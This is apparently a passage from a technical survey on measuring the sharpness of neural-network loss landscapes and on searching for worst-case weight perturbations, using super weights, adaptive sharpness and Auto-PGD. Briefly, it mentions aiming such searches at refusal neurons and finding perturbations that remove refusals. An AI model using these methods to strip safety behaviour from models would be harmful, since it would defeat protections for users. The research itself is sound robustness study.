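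Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment in five models using the published locations. Perplexity rose sharply in all five. The drop in accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, varied more. Zeroing one weight lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 80% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Zeroing two lowered OLMo-7B's accuracy only from 73% to 61%, although its perplexity rose from 10 to 42,024.

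In five other models, they zeroed the two largest down-projection weights and saw almost no change. They take this as evidence that super weights are not universal. The test only weakly supports that conclusion, because Yu and colleagues had already shown that zeroing large weights is usually harmless and that activation spikes identify the important ones. These five models may have super weights that a ranking by size misses.

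In a second experiment, Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B without trying to damage it. When they trained only the 100 largest weights and froze the rest, ARC-Easy accuracy fell from 61% to 25%. In one run where they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down projections, accuracy rose to 64%. The location of a sparse change can evidently matter more than the number of weights changed.

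*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar dependence at a larger scale. Mixture-of-experts models route each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and a very small number of these experts are pivotal. A search can also restrict δ to a group of parameters chosen in advance, such as the neurons most involved in refusing harmful requests.

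Super weights also show how much the norm affects which perturbations count as small. The largest weight in OLMo-1B has a magnitude of 0.83, so zeroing its two super weights moves the parameters an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.2. That is less than half the 3.14 that Chen and colleagues measured for ordinary fine-tuning of a larger model. Spread evenly over OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion parameters, a distance of 1.2 would change each one by 0.00003. Zeroing the two weights raises perplexity from 13 to 47,951, so an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.2 around the original parameters contains at least one perturbation this damaging.

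An ℓ∞ search with a radius of 0.001 cannot set a weight of that size to zero, even though it allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 36, thirty times as long. A model could therefore look robust under an ℓ∞ limit and still depend on two weights.

### The rescaling problem

All the norms so far measure absolute changes to the parameters, so their results depend on the rescaling described earlier, in which one layer grows while the next shrinks. For example, a network that computes f = w₁w₂x gives the same output for every input whether its weights are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1).

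Their gradients differ. The gradient of f with respect to (w₁, w₂) is (w₂x, w₁x). For x = 1, this is (1, 1) at the balanced weights (1, 1), with length 1.41, and (0.1, 10) at the unbalanced weights (10, 0.1), with length 10. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.1 can raise the output from 1 to about 1.15 in the balanced network and to about 2 in the unbalanced one. With weights (100, 0.01), the output can reach 11. Rescaling the weights in this way can make the worst-case change as large as we like without changing what the unperturbed network computes.

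Kwon and colleagues credit Dinh and colleagues (2017) with pointing out this problem in networks with ReLU activations. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. We can therefore multiply the weights entering a neuron by c and divide the weights leaving it by c without changing the network's function. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) states the general rule for networks with one hidden layer, where each neuron can have its own factor. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore has 1,000 scales we can change freely. Reordering the neurons also preserves the function, but it leaves every distance the same and so doesn't affect sharpness.

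When Stutz and colleagues doubled the weights of an image classifier, the top eigenvalue of its Hessian fell from 1,990 to 505. When they halved the weights, it rose to 7,936. Neither change affected the classifier's robustness to input attacks. Both results are close to the expected fourfold change, since doubling the weights makes a step of fixed length half as large relative to them, which divides the curvature by four. At a minimum of the loss, the worst-case sharpness for a small fixed ℓ2 radius would be almost 16 times as large for the scaled-down version as for the scaled-up one.

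Rescaling can also widen the gap between the worst direction and a random one within a single model. For example, a model might consist of 1,000 separate copies of the two-weight network with x = 1, each trained to output 1, with half the sum of the squared errors as the loss. If every weight is 1, the highest curvature is 2 and the average over all directions is 1. Changing the weights of one copy to (10, 0.1) leaves the function the same but raises the highest curvature to 100 and the average to only 1.05. The worst direction goes from twice as damaging as an average one to 95 times as damaging.

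Weight decay discourages such lopsided scales, because (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares of any two weights whose product is 1. But it does not guarantee that a trained language model's weights are well balanced, so part of a gap between the damage from random and worst-case perturbations could come from how the model's parameters happen to be scaled.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the use. A comparison of two trained functions needs a limit that changes with the weights, so that (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) get the same answer. A plain ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit suits someone studying hardware faults that add errors of fixed size to stored weights, because the network with weights (10, 0.1) is more fragile to an error of 0.1.

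### Limiting each layer relative to its size

One repair gives every layer its own radius, in proportion to the length of its weights. For the parameters θ⁽ˡ⁾ of layer l, the limit is

$$\|\delta^{(l)}\|_2\le\rho\,\|\theta^{(l)}\|_2\quad\text{for every layer } l$$

Here ρ is a fraction rather than a distance, so ρ = 0.01 lets each layer move by 1% of its own length. Stutz and colleagues use this constraint in their measurements of flatness. To project onto it, the search checks each layer separately and shrinks any perturbation that is too long. The best single step is the ℓ2 step within each layer:

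$$\delta^{(l)}=\rho\,\|\theta^{(l)}\|_2\,\frac{g^{(l)}}{\|g^{(l)}\|_2}$$

In the two-weight network, each weight is a layer. With ρ = 0.1, the weights (1, 1) can grow to (1.1, 1.1), and the weights (10, 0.1) can grow to (11, 0.11). The output rises to 1.21 in both cases, so the rescaling no longer affects the result.

The layerwise constraint also limits how much of the perturbation can go into any one layer. If the ℓ2 norm of each layer's perturbation is at most ρ times the norm of that layer's parameters, the whole perturbation has norm at most ρ‖θ‖₂. An ℓ2 ball of that radius contains all these perturbations, as well as ones concentrated entirely in one sensitive layer, so its worst case is at least as bad. Sun and colleagues found that normalisation layers are especially vulnerable to small parameter changes, so how the constraint treats them can matter a good deal. Stutz and colleagues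 left batch-normalisation parameters out of the directions they used to plot the loss.

A radius for each layer doesn't correct for every kind of rescaling. Kwon and colleagues rule out layerwise scaling because a network can rescale one neuron without changing its neighbours. Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, with incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weights (1, 1), and all its signals are positive. For x = 1, the best layerwise step raises the output by about 4ρ. If we multiply the first incoming weight by 10 and divide the matching outgoing weight by 10, the function stays the same, but the best step now raises the output by about 20ρ. The large incoming weight increases the radius for its whole layer, so the step can also change the other neuron's incoming weight by more.

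### Scaling each parameter by its own size

Kwon and colleagues solve this by measuring the change in each parameter as a fraction of that parameter:

$$\left\|\frac{\delta}{|\theta|}\right\|_p\le\rho$$

The division is entry by entry. The worst-case rise in loss under this limit is called *adaptive sharpness*. With p = ∞ and ρ = 0.01, every parameter can change by up to 1% of its own value.

The best step follows from a change of variables. Write δ = |θ|u, so that u holds the relative changes. The slope with respect to uᵢ is |θᵢ|gᵢ, and the limit on u is an ordinary norm limit. The earlier solutions then give

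$$\delta=\rho\,\frac{\theta^2 g}{\|\theta g\|_2}\ \ (p=2),\qquad \delta=\rho\,|\theta|\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\ \ (p=\infty)$$

with all products taken entry by entry. A full search can use the same trick by updating and projecting u instead of δ. This avoids projecting onto a stretched ball, for which there is no simple formula.

The scaling can change which parameters the search alters most. For g = (4, 2, 2, 1), θ = (0.1, 1, 0.5, 2) and ρ = 0.1, the adaptive ℓ2 step is about (0.001, 0.066, 0.017, 0.132). Because of the scaling, larger parameters move more, even though the largest has the gentlest slope and the smallest has the steepest.

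If rescaling multiplies a parameter by c, the distance it can move is also multiplied by c, while its slope is divided by c. These effects cancel for each parameter separately, so adaptive sharpness stays the same even when each neuron is rescaled by a different factor. In the example with two hidden neurons, the best adaptive ℓ2 step raises the output by 2ρ before and after rescaling.

A parameter that is exactly zero can't move at all under this limit. Kwon and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a small constant to |θᵢ|, 0.01 in their experiments. For a parameter of 0.02, that constant increases the allowed change by half, so the limit is no longer purely relative. The box that Keskar and colleagues used is much further from a relative limit, because it limits each change to ε(|θᵢ| + 1). A parameter of 0.02 can move by 1.02ε and one of 0.2 by 1.2ε, so for small parameters the box is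 nearly an absolute limit.

A relative limit is a natural model of rounding in floating-point formats, where the error grows with the size of the number. In bfloat16, for example, rounding changes a number by at most about 0.4% of its value. But a relative limit is a poor model of zeroing weights, because setting any weight to zero is a relative change of 1, whether it is a super weight or one of the thousands that don't matter. Andriushchenko and colleagues used an adaptive ℓ∞ radius of 0.002 in their main experiments on vision transformers, which is too small for any search to zero a weight.

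### Which symmetries remain in transformers

Several parts of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can be rescaled with little or no change to the network's output. Andriushchenko and colleagues list these rescalings for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The parameters of a normalisation layer can grow while the weights after it shrink. In the attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each patch or token draws on the others, the query matrix can grow while the key matrix shrinks, because the network uses only their product. When two linear layers have a GELU activation between them, one can grow while the other shrinks, but the output is only approximately preserved, since GELU behaves almost like ReLU for large inputs. A linear layer before a normalisation layer can be rescaled on its own. Elementwise adaptive sharpness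 is invariant to all of these rescalings, though only approximately in the GELU case.

Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that attention has a much larger symmetry that adaptive sharpness misses. If a layer uses two matrices G and H only through the product GHᵀ, we can insert any invertible matrix A and its inverse between them:

$$GH^{\top}=(GA^{-1})(HA^{\top})^{\top}$$

Scaling by a single number is the special case in which A is a multiple of the identity matrix. Other choices of A mix the columns of G and H. In the simple attention layer that da Silva and colleagues consider, these symmetries make half of the parameters redundant.

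Elementwise scaling can make sharpness depend on how the parameters are rotated. If A is a rotation, it preserves all ℓ2 distances, so ordinary ℓ2 sharpness stays the same. But the individual entries change. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), so under elementwise scaling the second entry can move, although it was fixed before. Adaptive sharpness can therefore give two different values for the same function.

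Da Silva and colleagues remove the ambiguity by treating all parameter settings related by these symmetries as a single point. They measure distance between such points and perturb the network along curved paths, called *geodesics*, instead of straight lines. Keeping only the first-order part of these paths recovers existing adaptive measures. The symmetry allows more than one way to measure length, and they test two, so this approach does not determine a single correct norm.

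### Why the scale of the output layer matters

The final layer produces a score, or *logit*, for each possible answer. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves the top answer unchanged but makes the model much more confident. Because the probabilities change, this scaling is not a symmetry of the network, and adaptive sharpness doesn't cancel it.

Suppose there are two answers and the right one leads by 2 in logits, so the cross-entropy loss is 0.127. Shrinking the output weights by 10% cuts the lead to 1.8 and raises the loss by 0.026. If we first multiply the output weights by 10, the lead is 20, and the same 10% reduction raises the loss by only about 0.00000001. Both models give the right answer before and after the perturbation, but the more confident one appears much flatter.

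Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measure sharpness after dividing the logits by their standard deviation across the K possible answers, a fix that they take from Tsuzuku and colleagues (2020):

$$\tilde f_i=\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K (f_j-\bar f)^2}}$$

where f̄ is the average logit. Multiplying the output layer by a positive number then has no effect. The normalisation also hides real changes in confidence. That matters little for multiple-choice accuracy, but it can matter for a language model that samples its words at random from the predicted probabilities.

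### Whether a corrected measure predicts performance

Kwon and colleagues argued for adaptive sharpness partly because it tracked the gap between training and test loss better than ordinary sharpness did. They measured this across small image classifiers with Kendall's rank correlation τ, the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. τ rose from 0.17 with ordinary sharpness to 0.64 with adaptive sharpness under ℓ2 limits, and from 0.26 to 0.62 under ℓ∞ limits.

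The advantage did not carry over to larger, more modern networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured worst-case adaptive ℓ∞ sharpness in 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different settings, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. With normalised logits, sharpness separated models trained with dropout and stochastic depth, which randomly switch off parts of a network during training, from those trained without them, but it did not separate good models from bad ones. Without the normalisation, the flattest models tended to have the highest test error.

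They found that sharpness was also a poor predictor of error in language models. They used 50 copies of BERT, an early transformer for text, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. The copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95% on one set of unusual sentences, yet the correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04 on any test set.

One possible explanation was that these networks were too far from a minimum, so the slope could have dominated the measurement. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, and kept only those with at most 1% training error. They compared 12 definitions of sharpness, which differed in whether they used ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limits, average or worst cases, ordinary or adaptive scaling, and normalised or unnormalised logits. Among convolutional networks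 trained with the same data augmentation, adaptive ℓ∞ sharpness tracked test error well. Across all the convolutional networks, however, the correlation was only 0.30 for one treatment of the logits and −0.36 for the other. For the transformers without logit normalisation, it was −0.68, so sharpness put about 84% of pairs of networks in the wrong order.

Even in a very simple model, average-case and worst-case sharpness can rank two predictors in opposite orders. In a *diagonal linear network*, each coefficient βᵢ of a linear predictor is the product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, with a suitable rescaling of the weights, average-case sharpness at a minimum is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, while worst-case sharpness is proportional to the largest. The predictor (1, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because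 its coefficients sum to 1 rather than 2, but sharper in the worst case, because its largest coefficient is 1 rather than 0.5. If we scale the perturbations by |w| instead, average-case sharpness depends on the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 1 for both predictors.

Whether one model appears more fragile than another can depend on the norm, the scaling and the treatment of the logits.

Two later papers look for sharpness measures that correlate better with performance. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the weak correlations in transformers to symmetries that adaptive sharpness misses, and report strong correlations for their geodesic measure on both image and text models. In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) measure how unevenly a layer's curvature is spread across directions. They divide each Hessian eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues, which cancels the layer's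 scale, and compute the negative Rényi entropy of the resulting fractions, which is high when a few directions hold most of the curvature. They report a strong and consistent correlation with performance on new data.

Rényi sharpness is unsuitable as a measure of worst-case damage because it divides by the total curvature. A layer with curvatures of 100 and 1 has the same Rényi sharpness as one with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, but starting from a minimum of the loss, a short step of the same length can raise the loss 100 times as much in the first layer.

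## How the result depends on steps, step size and restarts

A search returns one allowed perturbation, δ̂. The rise in loss there is a lower bound on the worst-case sharpness:

$$L(\theta+\hat\delta)-L(\theta)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)$$

A large measured rise in loss shows that the worst case is at least that bad, however crude the search was, but a small one may only mean that the search failed. More computation can narrow the gap between the measured rise and the true worst case, but we can't tell from the search how much of the gap remains. When several searches cover the same allowed set and the same data, each gives a lower bound on the same worst case, so the highest result is the one to report, not the average.

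Failed searches have many times led researchers to overestimate how well models resist input attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) re-tested 49 image classifiers with a stronger set of attacks, called AutoAttack, and found lower accuracy than their designers had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for eight. The accuracy of one classifier of handwritten digits fell from 64% to zero.

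### Steps and step size

Whether a step is too long or too short depends on the radius. Suppose a network has one parameter, which may move by at most a radius of 0.1 in either direction, and moving it by x raises the loss by 40x − 400x². The rise peaks at 1 when x = 0.05 and is back to zero at x = 0.1. A search starts at x = 0 and takes 20 uphill steps of fixed length. With steps of 0.001, it only gets to x = 0.02, where the rise is 0.64, and needs more steps to reach the peak. With steps of 0.2, it jumps to the edge at 0.1, then to the opposite edge at −0.1, and keeps bouncing between them without finding any rise, however many steps it takes.

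The plain update δ + ηg moves δ by η times the length of the gradient g, so the same η gives long steps in one network and short steps in another. Many searches therefore rescale the gradient to a fixed length. For a search that starts near the centre of a ball of radius ρ to reach the surface, the number of steps times their length must then be at least ρ. To cross from one side of the ball to the other, it must be at least 2ρ. Rothen and colleagues point out that using more, smaller steps improves the result but takes more computation.

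The loss can stop rising before the search reaches the maximum. Croce and Hein attacked four image classifiers with 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, using seven fixed step sizes from one hundredth of the radius to twice the radius. The loss tended to level off after a few steps, and at every step size it ended lower than with their adaptive method.

### Auto-PGD

That adaptive method, Auto-PGD, leaves the user only one setting to choose, the number of steps. The step size η starts at 2ρ, enough to cross the whole allowed set. If u is the uphill direction at the current perturbation, one round is

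$$z=P(\delta_t+\eta u),\qquad \delta_{t+1}=P\big(\delta_t+0.75\,(z-\delta_t)+0.25\,(\delta_t-\delta_{t-1})\big)$$

The last term is *momentum*, a fraction of the previous move. The search makes the new move z − δₜ in full if it is the same as the previous one, but only half of it if it is the exact reverse, which reduces bouncing back and forth.

Auto-PGD decides whether to halve the step size at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and the gaps between checkpoints then shrink from 19% to 6% of the total. With 20 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 5, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 19. The algorithm halves η in either of two cases:

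- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and η was not halved there.

Each time the search halves η, it returns to the best perturbation it has found so far. The long early steps explore the allowed set, and the shorter later steps climb the best peak found. In the one-parameter example, ignoring momentum, the search first bounces between the edges of the allowed set. After two halvings, it steps from x = 0 to the peak at x = 0.05.

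Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD to parameters to avoid tuning the step size for each network. Their search starts from a random allowed perturbation and maximises the cross-entropy on a batch. It multiplies each parameter's update by the parameter's size, because the limit on its perturbation is also proportional to its size. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.002, for example, a parameter of 0.5 can move by 0.001 in either direction, and one of 0.05 by 0.0001. The first step is long enough for each parameter to cross its own range. If both took steps of the same absolute length, a step that suited the larger parameter would be ten times too long for the smaller one.

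Auto-PGD usually gives a modest improvement over a well-chosen fixed step size. Croce and Hein compared it with six fixed-step searches on 43 classifiers, using cross-entropy as the loss, and it beat the best of the six on 32. Average accuracy under attack was 54.0% with Auto-PGD and 54.8% with the fixed-step version that most often did best. The main benefit of Auto-PGD is that it doesn't require finding the right step size for each network.

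### Whether 20 steps are enough

Andriushchenko and colleagues used 20 steps of Auto-PGD in their experiments. To check that this was enough, they repeated one measurement with 50, 100 and 200 steps, and the sharpness values did not visibly change. This is better evidence than a flat loss curve from a single run, because Auto-PGD's checkpoints depend on the total number of steps. A 200-step search can first halve the step size η after 44 steps, compared with five for a 20-step search, so the longer search explores more widely.

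The test covered only ResNet-18 image classifiers (about 11 million parameters) trained on CIFAR-10, and used the adaptive ℓ∞ norm and normalised logits. For this measure, the paper lists radii from 0.001 to 0.008, so no parameter could move by more than 0.8% of its value. The result may not carry over to an ℓ2 search in a language model with billions of parameters. The number of steps a search needs depends on its starting point and on the spread of curvatures, as in the quadratic valley.

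A small error also matters less for ranking networks by sharpness, as Andriushchenko and colleagues wanted to do, than for finding the shortest perturbation that breaks a model. A search that finds 80% of the maximum in every network still ranks them correctly, but finding the shortest perturbation requires the maximum itself.

### Random restarts

Each run can stop at a different peak, so researchers often repeat a search from several random starts and keep the best result. If 10% of starts lead to the highest peak, ten restarts miss it 35% of the time, and getting that below 1% takes 44 restarts. Even if 20 independent restarts all end at the same loss, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of starts lead to a higher one.

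The perturbations from different restarts can also be compared by their cosine similarity. In a space of seven billion dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/84,000, so even a cosine of 0.1 is far more similarity than chance would produce. If several restarts reach the same loss with cosines near zero, the model has several distinct harmful directions. If the cosines are near 1 or −1, the perturbations lie along nearly the same line.

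Restarts can partly make up for a weaker algorithm. In the one case where AutoAttack did not lower the reported accuracy, the original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 steps, far more computation than AutoAttack needs. The two results differed by 0.03 percentage points.

### One batch or a whole benchmark

A search maximises the loss on the examples it uses, and the perturbation it finds may do much less harm to others. Suppose the average gradient over a large benchmark has length 1, and each example's gradient differs from it by a random vector of length 30. Averaging over a batch of 100 examples shrinks this difference to about 3. In a space with billions of dimensions, the difference is almost perpendicular to the average gradient, so the batch gradient has a length of about √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. The table shows the effect of a short ℓ2 step of length ρ along the batch gradient:

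| Examples in the batch | Rise in loss on the batch | Rise in loss on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.16ρ | 0.32ρ |
| 10,000 | 1.04ρ | 0.96ρ |

A step along the true average gradient would raise the benchmark loss by ρ. The search on 100 examples therefore overstates the possible damage to the benchmark about threefold, and the perturbation it finds raises the benchmark loss by only about ρ/3.

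Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the batch size from 16 to 128 on CIFAR-10 and found that sharpness changed only slightly, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. But all of these batches were small, and they computed each score on the same images they had used for the search. The test therefore shows that their measure is stable across these batch sizes, but not that a perturbation found on 16 images harms the rest of the dataset.

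Averaging separate searches over batches can also overstate or understate the damage that a single perturbation can do. Giving each batch its own perturbation raises the average, but searches that fall short of their batch's maximum lower it.

The choice of examples within a batch can also matter. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, perturbed the parameters of image classifiers while training them on attacked images. For each batch, they took several gradient steps and rescaled the perturbation after each step to a fixed fraction of the parameters' length. Perturbations based only on low-loss examples stopped the classifiers from overfitting to the attacked images. With high-loss examples, the overfitting continued and robustness got worse. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack at the end of training was 58.0% with their low-loss method and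 54.6% with perturbations based on every example.

These results are about training, but a search for damaging perturbations could use the same filter. Leaving out questions the model already gets wrong would keep the search from wasting steps on them.

### Rounding errors

The shortest fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues measured changed the parameters by an ℓ2 distance of 0.071. The 16-bit rounding described earlier could erase most of a change that small. Spread evenly over seven billion parameters, it is about 0.00000085 per parameter. In bfloat16, adding this amount leaves any parameter larger than about 0.00024 in magnitude unchanged. If the parameters follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 99% of them stay the same in bfloat16, and about 92% do in float16, which has finer gaps between numbers.

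Rounding can also make a perturbation longer. Suppose a perturbation of length 0.071 changes only a million parameters, by 0.000071 each, and these parameters are all close to 0.02. In bfloat16, this change is slightly more than half the gap between neighbouring numbers, so rounding moves each parameter by the full gap of 0.00012. The stored perturbation then has a length of 0.12, well outside the intended radius.

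Keeping δ in a separate 32-bit list does not help if the software converts θ + δ to 16 bits before it multiplies matrices. A simple safeguard is to subtract the original parameters from those the model actually uses and measure the length of the difference. The problem is less serious at the distances in the published landscape plots. At α = 0.0005, the typical change to a parameter near 0.02 is about four times the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values.

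Gradients can also vanish when a model gives the right answer a probability extremely close to 1. The cross-entropy gradient is then so small that the computer may round it to zero, leaving the search with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 classifier with 81% accuracy on unperturbed images. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 80%, whereas the full set of attacks lowered it to 40%. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's predictions, restored the gradient and made a cross-entropy attack much more effective.

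### Tracing the path of a search

Rothen and colleagues plot the increase in loss from the start at every step of a projected gradient ascent. They call this *gradient ascent path tracing* and use it to compare training methods for their Higgs boson classifiers. If the curve is still climbing at the last step, the search needed more steps.

A curve of loss against steps differs from a landscape plot, which follows one fixed direction. The search can change direction at every step, and the horizontal axis counts steps rather than distance. If the steps follow the raw gradient, the search also moves further in the same number of steps on a network with steeper slopes. Plotting the length of δ alongside the loss shows how much of the difference between two curves comes from how far each search moved.

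Rothen and colleagues also use the highest loss to estimate the average rise in loss at a given distance, assuming that a network with a lower maximum usually has a lower average too. The diagonal linear networks described earlier are a counterexample.

### Measuring curvature along a known direction

Some measurements avoid the search altogether by testing a direction that training has already supplied. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, study *critical sharpness*, defined as

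$$\lambda_c=\frac{2}{\eta_c}$$

where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next training update would raise the loss. To find it, they double or halve the learning rate until the loss crosses its starting value, and then narrow the interval by repeated bisection. Once the direction is known, this usually takes five or six forward passes and no further gradients. Computing the top Hessian eigenvalue can take hundreds of iterations, and it often needs second derivatives that fast attention software does not provide. With the cheaper measure, they could track curvature during the training of OLMo-2 models with up to seven billion parameters.

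Critical sharpness does not search for the steepest direction. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues:

$$\lambda_c=\frac{\sum_i c_i^2\lambda_i}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

where cᵢ is the component of the gradient along eigenvector i. It can therefore never exceed the top eigenvalue, and it can be far below it. In the valley with curvatures of 100 and 1, the gradient at the point (0.0001, 0.1) is (0.01, 0.1), which gives a critical sharpness of about 2. A model with low critical sharpness can still have a cliff in another direction.

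Even so, such low-compute measurements can track changes in the top eigenvalue during training. *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* (2026) uses a similar line search and reports a correlation of −0.91 between the accepted step size and the top eigenvalue for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The sign is negative because a more curved loss allows only shorter steps. Part of the correlation comes from both quantities drifting over time. With that trend removed, the correlation was between −0.60 and −0.70 on three architectures.

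Kalra and colleagues also measure how far a model can move along a fine-tuning update before its pre-training loss rises. This measurement is more relevant to ordinary fine-tuning than the worst case, because it tests the direction in which the model will move. A line search can also follow a worst-case direction once projected gradient descent has found one. The loss rises from the start along that direction, so the search needs a different target, such as the distance at which a benchmark score has halved.

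### How to check a search

A report of a worst-case search should include the loss and the length of δ at every step of every restart. It should also give the number of restarts and the best result and spread across them. These details are especially important when a paper describes the search only briefly, as Chen and colleagues do in their main text.

The next check is to hold δ fixed and measure its effect on examples the search did not use. If the damage persists, it isn't specific to the search data. Choosing the best of many restarts on these examples would bias the measurement again, so the restart should be chosen on a separate set. For a language model, the new examples should include other tasks, because a perturbation found on harmful requests might remove refusals but leave arithmetic intact.

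Running the same search at different radii can expose a failure. If a search that only caps the perturbation's length finds less damage at a larger radius, it has missed at least the perturbation it found at the smaller one. Starting the larger search from that perturbation fixes this failure. The check does not work for searches on a sphere, where the length is fixed and the smaller perturbation is not allowed at the larger radius.

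A stronger search used to check a result should change more than the number of steps. One CIFAR-10 classifier had a reported accuracy under attack of 66.9%, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy seemed to confirm this, leaving accuracy at 69.6%. Croce and Hein then ran Auto-PGD with a different loss, which divides the margin between the correct class and a chosen wrong class by a measure of the spread of the top logits, so that the scale of the logits doesn't matter. They targeted nine wrong classes in turn, and accuracy fell to 29.7%. Running the original search for longer might never have revealed the weakness, because the problem was the loss it maximised.

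## Why a steep direction exists when random directions are harmless

A short gradient search can find a perturbation that ruins a network, while thousands of random perturbations of the same length barely affect it. Much of this difference arises because, in a space with billions of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the steepest one.

### The gap on a slope

A short perturbation δ of length ρ changes the loss by about ρ‖g‖₂ cos φ, where φ is the angle between δ and the gradient g. The loss increases most, by about ρ‖g‖₂, when δ points along the gradient.

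We can choose d perpendicular axes with one along g. The squared cosines between δ and these axes add up to 1. A random δ is equally likely to point in any direction, so each squared cosine averages 1/d, and the typical cosine between δ and g is about 1/√d. A random direction therefore changes the loss by roughly ρ‖g‖₂/√d.

For seven billion parameters, √d is about 84,000. If the best step raises the loss by 1, a random step of the same length typically changes it by about 0.00001, and is equally likely to raise or lower it. Sun and colleagues prove a matching result for parameter perturbations. For small ρ, the worst-case rise is proportional to ρ, while the average rise over random directions is proportional to ρ², because averaging cancels the effects of the slope and leaves only those of the curvature.

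The factor √d applies only to very short steps. For ResNet-34, √d is about 4,700, so if only the slope mattered, a random perturbation would have to be thousands of times longer than one based on the gradient to do the same damage. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, it had to be only about ten times longer. Random shifts of 0.01 cut accuracy to 30.3%, not far from the 22.2% produced by shifts of 0.001 that followed the signs of the gradient. Over the longer distance, curvature adds damage that doesn't cancel.

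The chosen direction can still do harm across a wide range of sizes where random directions do little. In a German-to-English translation model, shifting the parameters by 0.01 along the gradient's signs cut the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 35.33 to 0.17, while using random signs cut it only to 34.82. At 0.1, both reduced it to zero.

### Average and largest curvature

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the comparison depends on the curvature. A random direction has on average 1/d of its squared length along each eigenvector of the Hessian H. The average and worst-case rises for a short perturbation are therefore

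$$\text{average}=\frac{\rho^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{d},\qquad \text{worst}=\frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}$$

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of all the eigenvalues and λmax is the largest. If no eigenvalue is negative, the worst rise can be anywhere from 1 to d times the average. It equals the average if all directions are equally curved, and it is d times the average if only one direction is curved at all.

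A trained network's loss curves much more in some directions than in others. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 828.6 for a ResNet-50 image classifier with ten classes, against a median of 0.0134 for the bulk of the eigenvalues. If the curvature stayed constant, a step of length 0.1 would raise the loss by about 4.1 in the steepest direction and by about 0.00007 in a direction with the median curvature. The exact ratio is uncertain because the small eigenvalues are noisy when estimated from only 128 images.

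Eight eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest. This roughly agrees with a theory that differences between the classes' average gradients create about as many steep directions as there are classes. If the same held for a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens, the model would have many steep directions, but they would still be a tiny fraction of its seven billion dimensions.

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) offers an explanation based on symmetry. Small changes to the network, the data or the distance measure can lead to a nearby, highly symmetric configuration, where symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be exactly zero and others to be equal. Returning to the original network breaks the symmetry, which spreads these eigenvalues into a bulk near zero and a few outliers. Arjevani analyses three-layer ReLU networks in detail and also applies the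 idea to transformers.

Depth can separate the eigenvalues too. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) derives the main part of the Hessian for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Suppose the network has L layers, and each weight matrix has r nonzero singular values of about the same size. Then r² eigenvalues are about L times as large as those in the bulk, and most of the others are zero if r is small. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and r = 10, there are 100 large eigenvalues and 19,800 in the bulk. L is far too small to explain the ratio of 62,000 in the ResNet-50, so depth can be only part of the reason.

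Gradients also tend to point toward the steep directions. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which gradients lay largely in the space spanned by the outlier eigenvectors. This helps a gradient search find those directions even when its random start has almost no component along them.

A network can have a low average curvature and still curve sharply in some directions, because negative eigenvalues can cancel positive ones in the trace. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that language models probably have negative eigenvalues. If half the directions had a curvature of 100 and the other half −100, the average would be zero, but the highest curvature would still be 100.

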